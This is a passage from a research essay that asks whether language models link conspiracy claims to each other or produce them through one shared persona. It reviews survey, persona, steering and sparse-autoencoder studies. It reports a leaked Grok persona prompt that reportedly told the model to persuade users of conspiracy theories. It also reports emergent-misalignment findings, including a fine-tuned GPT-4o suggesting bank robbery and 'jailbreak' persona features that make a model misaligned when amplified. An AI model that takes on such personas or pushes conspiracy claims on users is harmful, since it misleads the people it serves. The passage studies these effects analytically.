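where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the bias towards one end of the scale, and k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a model answers 4 both to "a secret group controls the economy" and to "no secret group controls the economy". On a scale with midpoint 3, half the difference between the answers is 0, so the estimated trait is neutral. The average answer is one point above the midpoint, so the bias is +1. A questionnaire with only the first statement would record the same model as leaning towards conspiracy theories.

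Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, but 9 to 16% of the differences between people. More capable models showed less bias, but still showed some. Meyer and colleagues did not test conspiracy items or personas, but conspiracy questionnaires lack the reversed items that would reveal this bias.

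A researcher also could not correct the scores by assuming that models always lean towards "yes". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) turned neutral questions about legal texts into yes-or-no questions, and all five models leaned towards "no" in English. Four of them did so even when the question was "Do you disagree...?", where "no" means agreement.

A shared way of answering can also make unrelated scores correlate. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, none of them about conspiracy theories. One component explained 47.1% of the differences between models across all the questionnaires. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far it avoided socially desirable answers. If conspiracy scores rose and fell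 together across models, the common cause might be a component like this, which would have little to do with distrust or a conspiratorial character.

### Answering as people of different backgrounds

In their next experiment, Corso and colleagues added a description of a survey participant to the prompt and asked how that person would answer. The descriptions came from a bank of more than 2,500 anonymised profiles based on real people. They split the profiles into two groups on each of five traits (age, sex, race, wealth and political affiliation), then took five profiles from each of the 32 combinations, for a total of 160.

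The models predicted more conspiracy belief for people who were non-white, older than 47, poorer or Republican. Corso and colleagues note that this matches survey findings, though they admit that splitting each characteristic in two is crude. The models' justifications also relied on social types, citing life experience and conservative views for older people, and university and critical thinking for younger people. These explanations may reveal little about how a model reached its score, because it had to give the score first. Corso and colleagues chose that order because of earlier warnings that a model's own argument could bias its score.

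The most consistent effect of the personas was to pull answers towards 3, the midpoint of the scale. They weakened both the agreement and the disagreement that the models had expressed without a persona. Disagreement weakened more, so on average the personas increased agreement with conspiracy claims.

That increase looks more like an effect of limited information than a conspiracy mindset activated by the personas, because answers moved towards the middle from both sides. A persona that gives someone's age and income but not their opinions provides little basis for an extreme guess. If one variable behind all the answers had risen, agreement should also have risen for the statements the models already accepted. The gaps between groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, are better evidence of a shared variable. But Corso and colleagues report these gaps only by group, without separating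 them by cluster, so it's unclear whether a given characteristic shifts answers in all five clusters together.

### Seeding a model with conspiracy beliefs

The most important test for the question of belief networks is the one in which Corso and colleagues told a model what a person already believed. It worked as follows:

1. They chose a source cluster, such as UFOs, and listed statements from it in the prompt under the heading "Beliefs".
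2. They asked the model to predict an answer to a statement from a target set, such as mistrust of science.
3. They repeated this for all 35 combinations of the five source clusters with seven targets (the five clusters and the two control sets).
4. When the source and target were the same cluster, they put 80% of its statements in the prompt and tested the model on the other 20%.

Average agreement rose above 4.5 in all five conspiracy clusters, with an increase of at least 2.3 points for UFOs. Agreement barely changed in the control sets, which rules out the simplest objection, that a long list of accepted statements makes a model agree with whatever comes next.

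The red herrings don't rule out text association, because they differ from the conspiracy items in subject and vocabulary as well as in what they claim. A better control would be a reversed statement on the same subject, such as "drug companies publish their trial results honestly". A model that predicts a conspiracy theorist's answers should score this statement low, while one that only assigns higher probability to talk of drug companies and secrecy after a list of conspiracy claims might score it high.

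The results also don't separate the network account from the common-cause account, because, as in the worked example, learning what somebody believes differs from changing it. Almost any competent predictor would expect a person who accepts dozens of statements about hidden truths to accept most of the others. A list of up to 47 statements also makes it impossible to tell which one affected the model's answers, whereas seeding the model with a single belief would at least identify the source.

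When Corso and colleagues combined the lists with demographic personas, the differences between groups shrank. This may be because the models use demographics mainly to estimate how conspiratorial someone is, and the lists already provide most of that information. But scores close to the maximum of 5 have little room to differ, so the gaps would have shrunk anyway.

The open-mindedness scores are harder to explain. People who think more open-mindedly tend to believe less in conspiracy theories, so a model that imitated believers accurately should have scored lower, but the scores rose slightly. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models either treated an interest in alternative explanations as open-mindedness or don't fully capture human psychology. Perhaps the models predict that conspiracy theorists will call themselves open-minded, as many do. But people's scores on this questionnaire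 are also self-reported, and they still correlate negatively with conspiracy belief. So whatever variable the list changed, it doesn't closely match the human conspiracy mindset.

### What results for each pair of clusters could show

If each cluster affected some clusters much more than others, that would seem to favour a network, while an equal rise in all of them would seem to favour a common cause. Corso and colleagues ran the combinations needed to check this, but their paper and its appendices give only averages, not results for individual pairs.

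The averages could hide large differences between source lists. If four of the five lists raised the UFO items to the maximum of 5 and the fifth left them at 2.5, barely above the baseline of 2.2, the average would still be 4.5.

Even so, an uneven set of results would not by itself be evidence for a network. If the only thing a list does is change how likely the speaker is to be a believer, the expected score on target cluster j after list i is

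s(i, j) = p(i) × B(j) + (1 − p(i)) × O(j),

where p(i) is the probability that the speaker is a believer after the model has read list i, and B(j) and O(j) are the average scores that believers and other people give to cluster j. Lists differ in how much they reveal. Accepting that governments keep secrets is weak evidence that someone is a conspiracy theorist, while accepting that space agencies hide aliens is strong evidence.

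As an invented example, suppose p is 0.4 for the list about hidden truths and 0.9 for the UFO list. Suppose also that believers score 4.5 on the power items and 4.0 on the science items, and that other people score 2.5 and 2.0.

| List in the prompt | Power items | Science items |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is hidden | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| UFOs | 4.3 | 3.8 |

The four results all differ, even though no links connect the clusters. A single common cause implies that replacing one list with another changes the score on each target j in proportion to B(j) − O(j), the gap between believers' scores and everyone else's. Here that gap is 2 points for both targets, so both scores rise by the same amount, 1 point.

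Now suppose the UFO list raised the science items to 4.6 and left the power items at 4.3. No single value of p could produce both figures. They could come from a link between UFO beliefs and mistrust of science, with the first leading to the second, or from a second, narrower common cause, such as a type of believer who cares about aliens and distrusts scientists but has little interest in secret governments. So, as with the surveys of people, results for each pair could be evidence against a single common cause but could not establish that the claims support each other.

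Corso and colleagues have made their code and data available, so other researchers could produce these results at modest cost. Shortening the lists until the scores no longer cluster near 5, and adding reversed statements, would help. Corso and colleagues also warn that merging several questionnaires may have made the items a less valid measure, and that by a "conspiratorial mindset" they mean agreement with those items. On that definition, the study shows that a list of conspiracy beliefs makes these models predict agreement with many others, but not how the models connect them.

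### A conspiracist persona in a commercial chatbot

Developers have also written personas of this kind for the public. In August 2025, the website of xAI's chatbot Grok exposed the hidden prompts for several of its characters. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quoted one for a "crazy conspiracist" with "wild conspiracy theories about anything and everything". The OECD's AI incident database has an entry on the exposure, *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), which lists coverage from 18 August.

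The passage that 404 Media quotes describes the websites and videos the conspiracist spends time on, a suspicion of everything, and a sincere belief in being right, but it doesn't list the theories the character should hold. According to 404 Media, the persona also had instructions to persuade users of theories such as one about a secret global cabal. Still, the request for theories about "anything and everything" leaves most of the content to the model.

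The Grok prompt reverses the seeding test, in which Corso and colleagues supplied the beliefs and left the model to infer the character. The prompt makes sense only if its writers expected a character description alone to bring out many conspiracy claims at once, as the common-cause account would predict. It isn't evidence that the account is right, since a prompt shows what its writers wanted, not how the model produces it. A useful experiment would give the same model a character description with no conspiracy claims and, separately, a list of claims with no character. If both prompts raised agreement with the same statements in the same proportions, that would suggest that the list works mainly by indicating what kind of person is speaking.

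## Consistency tests: whether one belief moves its neighbours

A consistency test changes or questions one of a model's beliefs and then measures its other beliefs. If the beliefs form a network, related ones should change with the first more than unrelated ones do.

These tests start from a single belief, whereas the cluster test by Corso and colleagues used whole lists of statements. But related claims usually have similar wording and subjects, so a model could connect them by resemblance alone. And even a single belief stated in a prompt is a clue to who is speaking.

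### One opinion, 64 topics

In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) gave role-playing models a single opinion and checked which other answers became more accurate. They used a 2018 survey in which 564 people in the US rated 64 statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true". An earlier factor analysis had sorted the statements into nine factors, or groups within which ratings tended to rise and fall together, but not across groups.

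Chuang and colleagues call these groups belief networks, but each factor is a hidden variable, so the groups are closer to the common-cause account than to the network account.

Conspiracy theories and paranormal claims appear in several factors. The survey mostly stated the accepted view of each subject, so the table gives the opposite belief.

| Factor | Statements | Conspiracy or paranormal beliefs in it |
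|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 4 | Explosives brought down the twin towers; Kennedy's assassination involved more than one gunman; Roosevelt knew about Pearl Harbor beforehand; vaccinations can cause autism |
| Ghost | 12 | Some people can talk to the dead; aliens have visited Earth; an alien craft crashed near Roswell |
| Psychics | 11 | Some people can read minds; aliens have abducted humans; US astronauts never landed on the Moon |
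| Religion | 8 | Evil spirits can control a person's actions |
| Trump | 10 | Barack Obama was not born in Hawaii; the Nazis did not murder about six million Jews |

The Moon hoax falls in the same factor as mind reading and the belief that lightning never strikes twice, perhaps because few people accept any of these. The vaccine claim in the Conspiracy factor is a medical error that need not involve a plot. The analysis also kept the nine factors uncorrelated, which would tend to hide any general conspiracy mindset shared by several of them.

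For each respondent, Chuang and colleagues told a model to play a person of the same age, education, politics and so on. They then added that respondent's rating of one statement, the one most strongly associated with its factor, and asked the model to rate the others. The table shows the average distance between the model's ratings and the respondent's.

| Model and factor tested | Demographics only | With an opinion from another factor | With an opinion from the same factor |
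|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Ghost | 2.58 | 2.26 | 1.26 |
| GPT-3.5, Conspiracy | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4o mini, Ghost | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini, Conspiracy | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Ghost | 1.82 | 1.93 | 1.36 |
| Mistral 7B, Conspiracy | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ghost | 2.36 | 2.70 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Conspiracy | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.00 |

Across all nine factors, an opinion from the same factor reduced GPT-3.5's average error from 1.70 to 1.34, while one from another factor left it at 1.67. The other models showed the same pattern. To compare factors, Chuang and colleagues calculated

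relative gain = (E(demographics) − E(same factor)) / (E(demographics) − E(answer given)),

where E is the average error and the last term is the error when the prompt also contained the person's answer to the question. The gain for the Ghost factor was between 32% and 61%, depending on the model. For the Conspiracy factor it was between 10% and 21%.

The conspiracy beliefs carried over to each other, but weakly. One of the four statements was in the prompt, so the result depends on three claims. Developers may have trained the models to reject those claims firmly. Or the Ghost statements may have gained more because they are closer in subject, in which case the experiment partly measured resemblance. Without the demographic details, adding the conspiracy opinion barely reduced GPT-3.5's error (from 1.80 to 1.76) and increased Llama's (from 2.11 to 2.77).

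A smaller error also doesn't show that accepting one conspiracy theory raised belief in another. As in surveys of people, the result could come from shared rejection of the theories.

Chuang and colleagues ruled out simple copying. In one check, the prompt called a statement certainly true and its reverse certainly false, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating a rating it had seen. The gains persisted, although Llama's average fell from 40% to 24%. They got similar results by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on respondents' ratings of one statement, but tried this only for the Ghost factor and a factor of partisan political claims.

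### Resemblance and exaggerated clusters

To find out how much of this depends on resemblance, researchers have to measure that resemblance. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 US adults to rate 64 statements adapted from opinion polls on public issues. They then gave GPT-4o one statement with an answer and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another, using 20,160 prompts to cover every pair of statements and all five possible answers.

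The correlations implied by GPT-4o's predictions matched the human ones well (r = 0.77), and still did for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning (r = 0.72). So a model can connect attitudes that aren't similar in meaning, such as views on climate change and on guns, which counts against the simplest text-association account. But similarity still biased the predictions. When two statements were less strongly associated among people than their similarity would suggest, GPT-4o ranked the association too high in 65% of cases.

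GPT-4o also exaggerated the associations. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while the model's clustered near −1 and 1. Part of this difference comes from the method, because each of the model's correlations used only five predictions with almost no randomness. Even a small, steady shift in those predictions could bring the correlation close to −1 or 1. Human correlations are lower partly because people who give the same answer to one question differ on the next.

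Other studies suggest that the exaggeration isn't only an artifact. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found that models were 9.7% less steerable towards people with unusual combinations of traits, such as liberals who want more military spending, and sometimes gave the stereotypical opinion instead. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) compared simulated answers about misinformation with three surveys of people and found that models overstated the association between believing a false story and sharing it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites further cases, including simulated philosophers whose answers correlate too strongly across questions.

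None of these studies measured correlations among conspiracy theories. But if the same bias applies, a model playing a believer will accept a more uniform set of theories than real believers do. A tight cluster of conspiracy claims in its answers could then reflect a stereotype of conspiracy theorists, which would make it poor evidence of both how people's beliefs fit together and links inside the model.

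### Pressure from other speakers

Some experiments test whether a model revises a belief after stating it. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models imitate 341 participants from an earlier study. Each model received a participant's demographic details and personality scores, rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other people's ratings, and could then revise its own. The network in this study was social, consisting of the people whose opinions a participant saw and chose to follow.

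The models reproduced the participants' initial beliefs poorly, with a correlation of 0.31 at best. Most also conformed more than the participants did. Proma and colleagues measured conformity by correlating the change in a participant's rating with the initial gap between that rating and the average of the others. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight of them. For Llama 3 8B it was 0.50.

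Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, in which six models imitated 391 UK participants who had read Reddit comments. The models changed their stances more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Neither study tested whether changing one belief affected another, but both are relevant because a model that readily adjusts to other speakers may change a related belief for that reason alone.

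Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, did measure related beliefs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 3,309 personas, each based on one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large US survey. A second copy of the model, the influencer, talked to each persona for 30 turns and tried to make one of its beliefs more extreme. The experiment worked as follows:

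1. The influencer chatted with the persona until it had identified a belief that was important to it.
2. The researchers asked the persona for another belief, "somehow distinct" from that one but following naturally from it.
3. The persona picked the belief that resonated with it least from a list of ten, such as a preference for mountains over beaches.
4. The influencer pushed the important belief. Every five turns, the persona answered questions about all three beliefs.

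The questions asked how important the belief was to the persona, how the persona felt about the belief's supporters and opponents, how much money and time the persona would give, and whether the persona would go to war for the belief or join a protest that might turn violent. On all of these, scores for the related belief rose along with those for the important one, while scores for the unimportant belief stayed comparatively low and stable. Seckin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have interconnected belief structures.

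The result is weaker than that, because all the examples printed in the paper are everyday beliefs and some of the related ones are close to paraphrases. For example, one persona's important belief was that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness. These are nearly the same belief, so anyone who became fanatical about one would become fanatical about the other.

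The comparison beliefs are also too trivial. A persona is unlikely to go to war over whether tea is more relaxing than coffee, however heated the conversation has become, so the low scores don't show that the effect stayed within a network of related beliefs. A fairer comparison would use a belief that mattered as much to the persona but concerned a different subject, such as religion when the influencer was talking about work. If that belief also became more extreme, the persona had probably become more fervent about everything.

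Seckin and colleagues never asked how likely a belief was to be true. A person can become more committed to a cause without becoming more confident in the claims behind it, so the study did not measure the strength of belief that matters for conspiracy theories. The researchers repeated the main comparisons on another model, Qwen3-8B, but not the test of related beliefs.

### Facts with and without neighbours

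Tests without personas avoid the question of whose beliefs the model is reporting. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structured beliefs, where a model also answers questions about neighbouring facts correctly, from isolated ones, where it knows only the fact itself. A belief would be isolated if, for example, a model knew who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 but little else about that person's career.

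They collected 2,000 facts about science, the arts, society and sport, with about eight neighbouring facts each. The score for a fact with m neighbours is

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is how often the model answers the main question correctly over repeated attempts, and p₁ to pₘ are the same figures for the neighbours. The second factor is a geometric mean, which penalises gaps heavily. If a model always gets the main fact right, gets three neighbours right 90% of the time and a fourth only 10% of the time, the score is 0.52. An ordinary average of the neighbours would give 0.70.

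Xu and colleagues then tested whether misleading context could change the models' correct answers. In a pilot, they used 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer. In the main experiment, accuracy fell less for facts with high scores. The table compares the top and bottom 35% of facts by score, among those that the model initially answered correctly every time.

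| Model | Fall in accuracy, high score (points) | Fall in accuracy, low score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

This fits the idea that neighbouring beliefs make each other harder to change. But Xu and colleagues didn't change the neighbours to see whether the main fact became easier to change. If a subject appears often in a model's training text, the model probably knows both the fact and its neighbours well, and the repetition could make the fact robust even if the beliefs aren't linked.

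An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that a belief can become robust in another way. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B didn't know and trained it to give the same answer whatever related or irrelevant text came before the question. Its average accuracy under misleading context was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best conventional training method they tried. The model had learned to keep its answer when the context changed, which needn't involve using neighbouring facts as support. The same training could presumably make a conspiracy claim hard to correct, and they warn that it could entrench false information. So resistance to correction is weak evidence that a claim belongs to a network.

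### Stability when something else is assumed

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring relations between particular claims. They borrow from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb the idea that a stable belief stays probable on the assumption of anything else the believer doesn't reject. Their score for a belief P is the share of such assumptions that it survives:

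γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x).

Here x is any other statement in the test set that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the threshold for counting as a belief. To estimate these probabilities, they trained probes on the models' activations to classify statements as true, false or neither. For Pr(P | x), they applied a probe to the model's activations on a sentence of the form "Given x, P". They set t to the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classed as beliefs.

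The tests covered 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A typical model's beliefs about which country a city is in held under 88% of assumptions on average, compared with 71% for beliefs about what drugs treat and 74% for word definitions. The probability of a belief taken alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

Stability was also somewhat related to behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then had a simulated user dispute each one three times. Confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effects were small, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36.

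None of the test statements was a conspiracy claim, and most of the assumptions were irrelevant to the belief being tested, as the location of Surat is to the location of Oslo. The score therefore mostly measures whether a belief survives irrelevant additions, while a belief network depends on the few relevant assumptions. The underlying estimates would be more useful than the score for finding those assumptions. An experimenter could compare Pr(P | x) with Pr(P) for each pair and look for pairs where x makes a large difference.

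Applying this to conspiracy theories would require changing the definition, which covers only beliefs and statements that the model doesn't reject. If a model rejects both the Moon hoax and the microchip claim, neither can appear in the calculation. Even with a changed definition, the calculation would give P(B | A) and not P(B | do(A)), because a model asked to assume the Moon hoax may also assume that governments lie more. It also wouldn't show whether such probabilities follow Bayes' theorem.

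### The missing control

None of these studies shows links that are specific to conspiracy claims. Only Chuang and colleagues clearly tested such claims, and they took their comparison opinions from other factors, which usually covered other subjects too. The missing control is a set of claims that resemble the starting belief as closely as the conspiracy claims do but involve no plot.

Suppose an experimenter gives a model the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings and then measures three false claims.

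| Claim | Involves a plot | Subject close to the Moon hoax |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines contain microchips that track people | Yes | No |
| Flu vaccines give people the flu | No | No |
| One side of the Moon never gets sunlight | No | Yes |

The experimenter would choose the two vaccine claims to be equally similar to the starting belief, by a measure like Ma and Powell's, and to be ones the model had rejected equally firmly beforehand. If the model's agreement with the microchip claim then rose much more than its agreement with the flu claim, the model would be connecting conspiracy theories in particular. If both rose by the same amount, it would more likely be treating the speaker as someone who gets facts wrong. A large rise in agreement with the sunlight claim would suggest that the shared subject mattered most.

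The experimenter should also start from the sunlight claim. If that claim raised belief in microchips as much as the Moon hoax did, the conspiratorial content of the hoax would have made no difference.

Much of the material for such a test already exists. In the survey that Chuang and colleagues used, the same people rated both conspiracy theories and ordinary misconceptions, such as the claim that humans lived alongside Tyrannosaurus rex. Results for individual pairs of claims, instead of averages for each factor, would show whether a model connects the Kennedy assassination theory more strongly with the 9/11 theory than with the dinosaur claim, and whether people do too. A stronger connection between the two theories in the model could still come from either direct links between them or the model taking on a conspiracist character.

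## Directions and features for a conspiracy theorist inside the model

If one variable inside a model drives all its conspiracy claims, an experimenter who finds it should be able to turn it up without mentioning a conspiracy theory in the prompt. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues did something close to this in a study published in *Science* in February 2026, when they steered a model's activations to make it answer as a conspiracy theorist would.

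### How a concept can be a direction

In Llama 3.1 8B, a token's activations at one layer form a list of 4,096 numbers. The list works like the coordinates of a point, and a direction is another list of the same length. If moving the activations along some direction makes the output more fearful, whatever the subject, researchers say the direction represents fear.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose a model used only two numbers per token. After prompts that tell it to speak as a conspiracy theorist, its activations average (3, 5), and after the same prompts without that instruction they average (3, 1). The difference, (0, 4), is the direction. Steering adds a multiple of it:

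h′ = h + εv,

where h is the original list, v is the direction and ε is the strength. A positive ε strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it.

Beaglehole and colleagues found their directions with an algorithm called a recursive feature machine. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, describe the procedure, using 400 statements in their own experiments:

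1. Ask the model what it thinks of general statements, such as "Life is what you make it".
2. In half of the prompts, put an instruction first, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.
3. Record the activations at a token near the end of each prompt.
4. Train a predictor f to tell from these activations whether the prompt contained the instruction.
5. Find the direction along which the predictor's output changes most.

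More exactly, the last step picks the direction v of length 1 that maximises the average of (∇f(h) · v)². Here ∇f(h) lists how fast the prediction changes with each number in h, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The experimenters repeat this for each layer, then steer nearly all the layers at once.

### The conspiracy theorist direction

MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that the researchers found a direction for "conspiracy theorist" by contrasting 100 prompts related to conspiracies with 100 others. They added this direction to a model that accepts images as well as text, and asked it to explain the origins of the "Blue Marble", the photograph of the Earth from Apollo 17. The model answered with the tone and perspective of a conspiracy theorist. UC San Diego's *A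 New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* describes a model that called an image of the Earth part of a NASA plot to hide that the Earth is flat. It also mentions a model that called the COVID vaccine poisonous, but not whether the same direction produced both answers.

ScienceBlog's *Peeking Inside the Secret Lives of AI Chatbots* reports that the direction also worked in Chinese, although it came entirely from English text. That is hard to explain if the model has only learned which words tend to follow which, because an English conspiracy page shares few words with a Chinese one. The text-association account could still explain it if the associations are between subjects instead of words. The researchers also combined the conspiracy theorist direction with one for Shakespeare, and the output showed both.

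The conspiracy theorist was one of many concepts in the study. The main test covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, fondness for particular places, experts in various fields, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. According to ScienceBlog, steering succeeded for roughly 80% of them in Llama 3.3 70B and about 63% in the older Llama 3.1 70B.

These rates depend heavily on details of the method. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and varied only the token from which they took the activations. Their choices included the token used in the original study, the token two places before it, and, at each layer, the token that drew most on the added instruction.

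| Class of concept | Token in the original study | Token two places earlier | Token that drew most on the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

A further change, which let the instruction affect some prompts more than others, raised the overall rate to about 95%. So failing to find a direction for a conspiracy claim is weak evidence that the model has no such direction, because the method may be at fault.

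### Why one direction is weak evidence of one cause

The Blue Marble answer fits the common-cause account well. The model supplied a suitable theory even though the experimenters never told it that a speaker believed in the Moon hoax or a flat Earth. However, this is only limited evidence for the account.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's log odds of asserting claim i depend on its activations through fixed weights wᵢ:

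logit P(claim i) = aᵢ + wᵢ · h.

Steering by εv changes the log odds of claim i by ε(wᵢ · v). It raises the log odds of every claim for which wᵢ · v is positive, whether or not those claims affect each other. A direction that raises the log odds of many conspiracy claims together is therefore not evidence for or against links among them.

The direction may not even represent a single variable. A model might store the Moon hoax as (1, 0) and vaccine microchips as (0, 1), and an instruction to play a conspiracy theorist might activate both. Subtracting the averages would then give (1, 1), the same direction that one shared variable could give, and adding it would activate both claims. A method that returns one direction per layer can't distinguish two separate variables from one shared variable.

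The prompts make this less likely if they followed the pattern that Davarmanesh and colleagues describe. "Life is what you make it" is unlikely to make a model represent claims about the Moon or vaccines, so the activations probably differed mainly because of the character it was playing. However, the experimenters would then have found a character because they had prompted the model to play one. If they had contrasted statements that the Moon landings were fake with statements that they were real, they might have found a direction for that claim instead, and a model could have both kinds of direction.

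Each published example is also a single answer. A count of successfully steered concepts measures how often the output expressed the concept, which a model can do through tone alone. It doesn't measure how much steering changed the model's agreement with particular claims, let alone whether a model that speaks as a believer represents those claims as true.

A better experiment would steer a model along the conspiracy theorist direction and have it rate the conspiracy theories and ordinary misconceptions in the survey that Chuang and colleagues used. If steering raised the model's agreement with both equally, "conspiracy theorist" would be too narrow a name for the direction.

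### Features that correspond to characters

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for such variables without naming the concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant list, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. For any given token, nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

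*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses this method to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on flawed data from a narrow domain makes it behave harmfully in general. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

Their autoencoder split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with each of them. Ten of them affected the harmful behaviour most. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the behaviour.

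Training on one subject strengthened a character, which was then a common cause of the changed answers on other subjects. Wang and colleagues got the same effect with reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer. Because a score carries so little information, they suspect the training draws on a representation the model already has.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. They compared versions trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with versions trained on good advice in the same field. The harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and "jailbreak" personas, the characters that users invoke to get a model to ignore its rules. It weakened features for the model's identity as an assistant. When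 they steered with about 30 promising features per model, one in five caused misalignment. The strongest, a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from those that had shifted most almost never caused misalignment.

Neither these kinds of feature nor OpenAI's toxic persona concerns conspiracy belief, and neither study was designed to find a feature that did. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts, so an answer that calmly claimed NASA faked the Moon landings might well not have counted as misaligned. The studies are evidence that models have internal variables for characters, but they support the existence of one for a conspiracy theorist only by analogy.

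If the analogy holds, the model may contain more than one conspiracy theorist character. On the same prompt, the three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced dreams of being worshipped, strict rules about the sexes, and calls to mass action. A conspiracy theorist direction could then be an average over several characters, such as the types of believer Franks and colleagues found in their interviews.

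Vetter and colleagues also looked for text that most activated the harmful features. The models' training text is undisclosed, so they searched a million web documents instead. They found recurring stories about villains, domination, and machines or people with harmful aims. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on generated questions and answers with the same content did, so the form of the text evidently matters as well as its subject. By the same reasoning, a model trained on more conspiracy pages might get better at predicting what believers write without becoming more likely to answer as a believer would.

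### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model in 2026 as a theory of where such characters come from. According to this theory, a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, because many kinds of people wrote the text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Andreas had proposed that a model infers who is writing, and the theory extends this idea by treating the assistant as another inferred character.

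The theory gives the common-cause account a mechanism. The conspiracy theorist would be one of the characters the model learned, and a prompt, steering or further training could each make it more prominent. The model would then produce many conspiratorial claims together, including some that were not in the prompt or training data. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training weakens assistant features and strengthens others, which fits this mechanism.

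But the theory doesn't rule out links between claims. The model may have learned that people who stop believing the Moon landings were faked usually trust health agencies more afterwards. If so, a simulated character that changed its mind about the landings would also change its mind about vaccines. The character would still be a common cause of its beliefs, but those beliefs would also affect each other.

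### What would show links between claims

To find links, an experimenter would need a separate representation for each claim. With the Moon hoax as A and vaccine microchips as B, the test could go as follows:

1. Find a direction for A by contrasting texts that treat it as true with texts that treat it as false. Varied writers, including debunkers and novelists, should appear on both sides, so that the direction doesn't just represent a type of writer.
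2. Remove whatever this direction shares with the conspiracy theorist direction. If c is the latter, with length 1, the remainder is v − (v · c)c.
3. Steer with the remainder and check that the model's belief in A changes, in its reasoning as well as in its answer to a direct question.
4. Measure the change in B and in unrelated claims.
5. Repeat the test while holding the activations along c at their usual level in all later layers.
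6. Do the same in reverse, starting from B.

If c captures distrust, holding it fixed helps distinguish a direct link from one that runs through distrust, because each structure then predicts a different pattern.

| Change inside the model | Direct link from A to B | Link through distrust | Common cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen A | B rises | B rises | B stays the same |
| Strengthen A, hold distrust fixed | B rises | B stays the same | B stays the same |
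| Strengthen distrust, hold A fixed | B stays the same | B rises | B rises |

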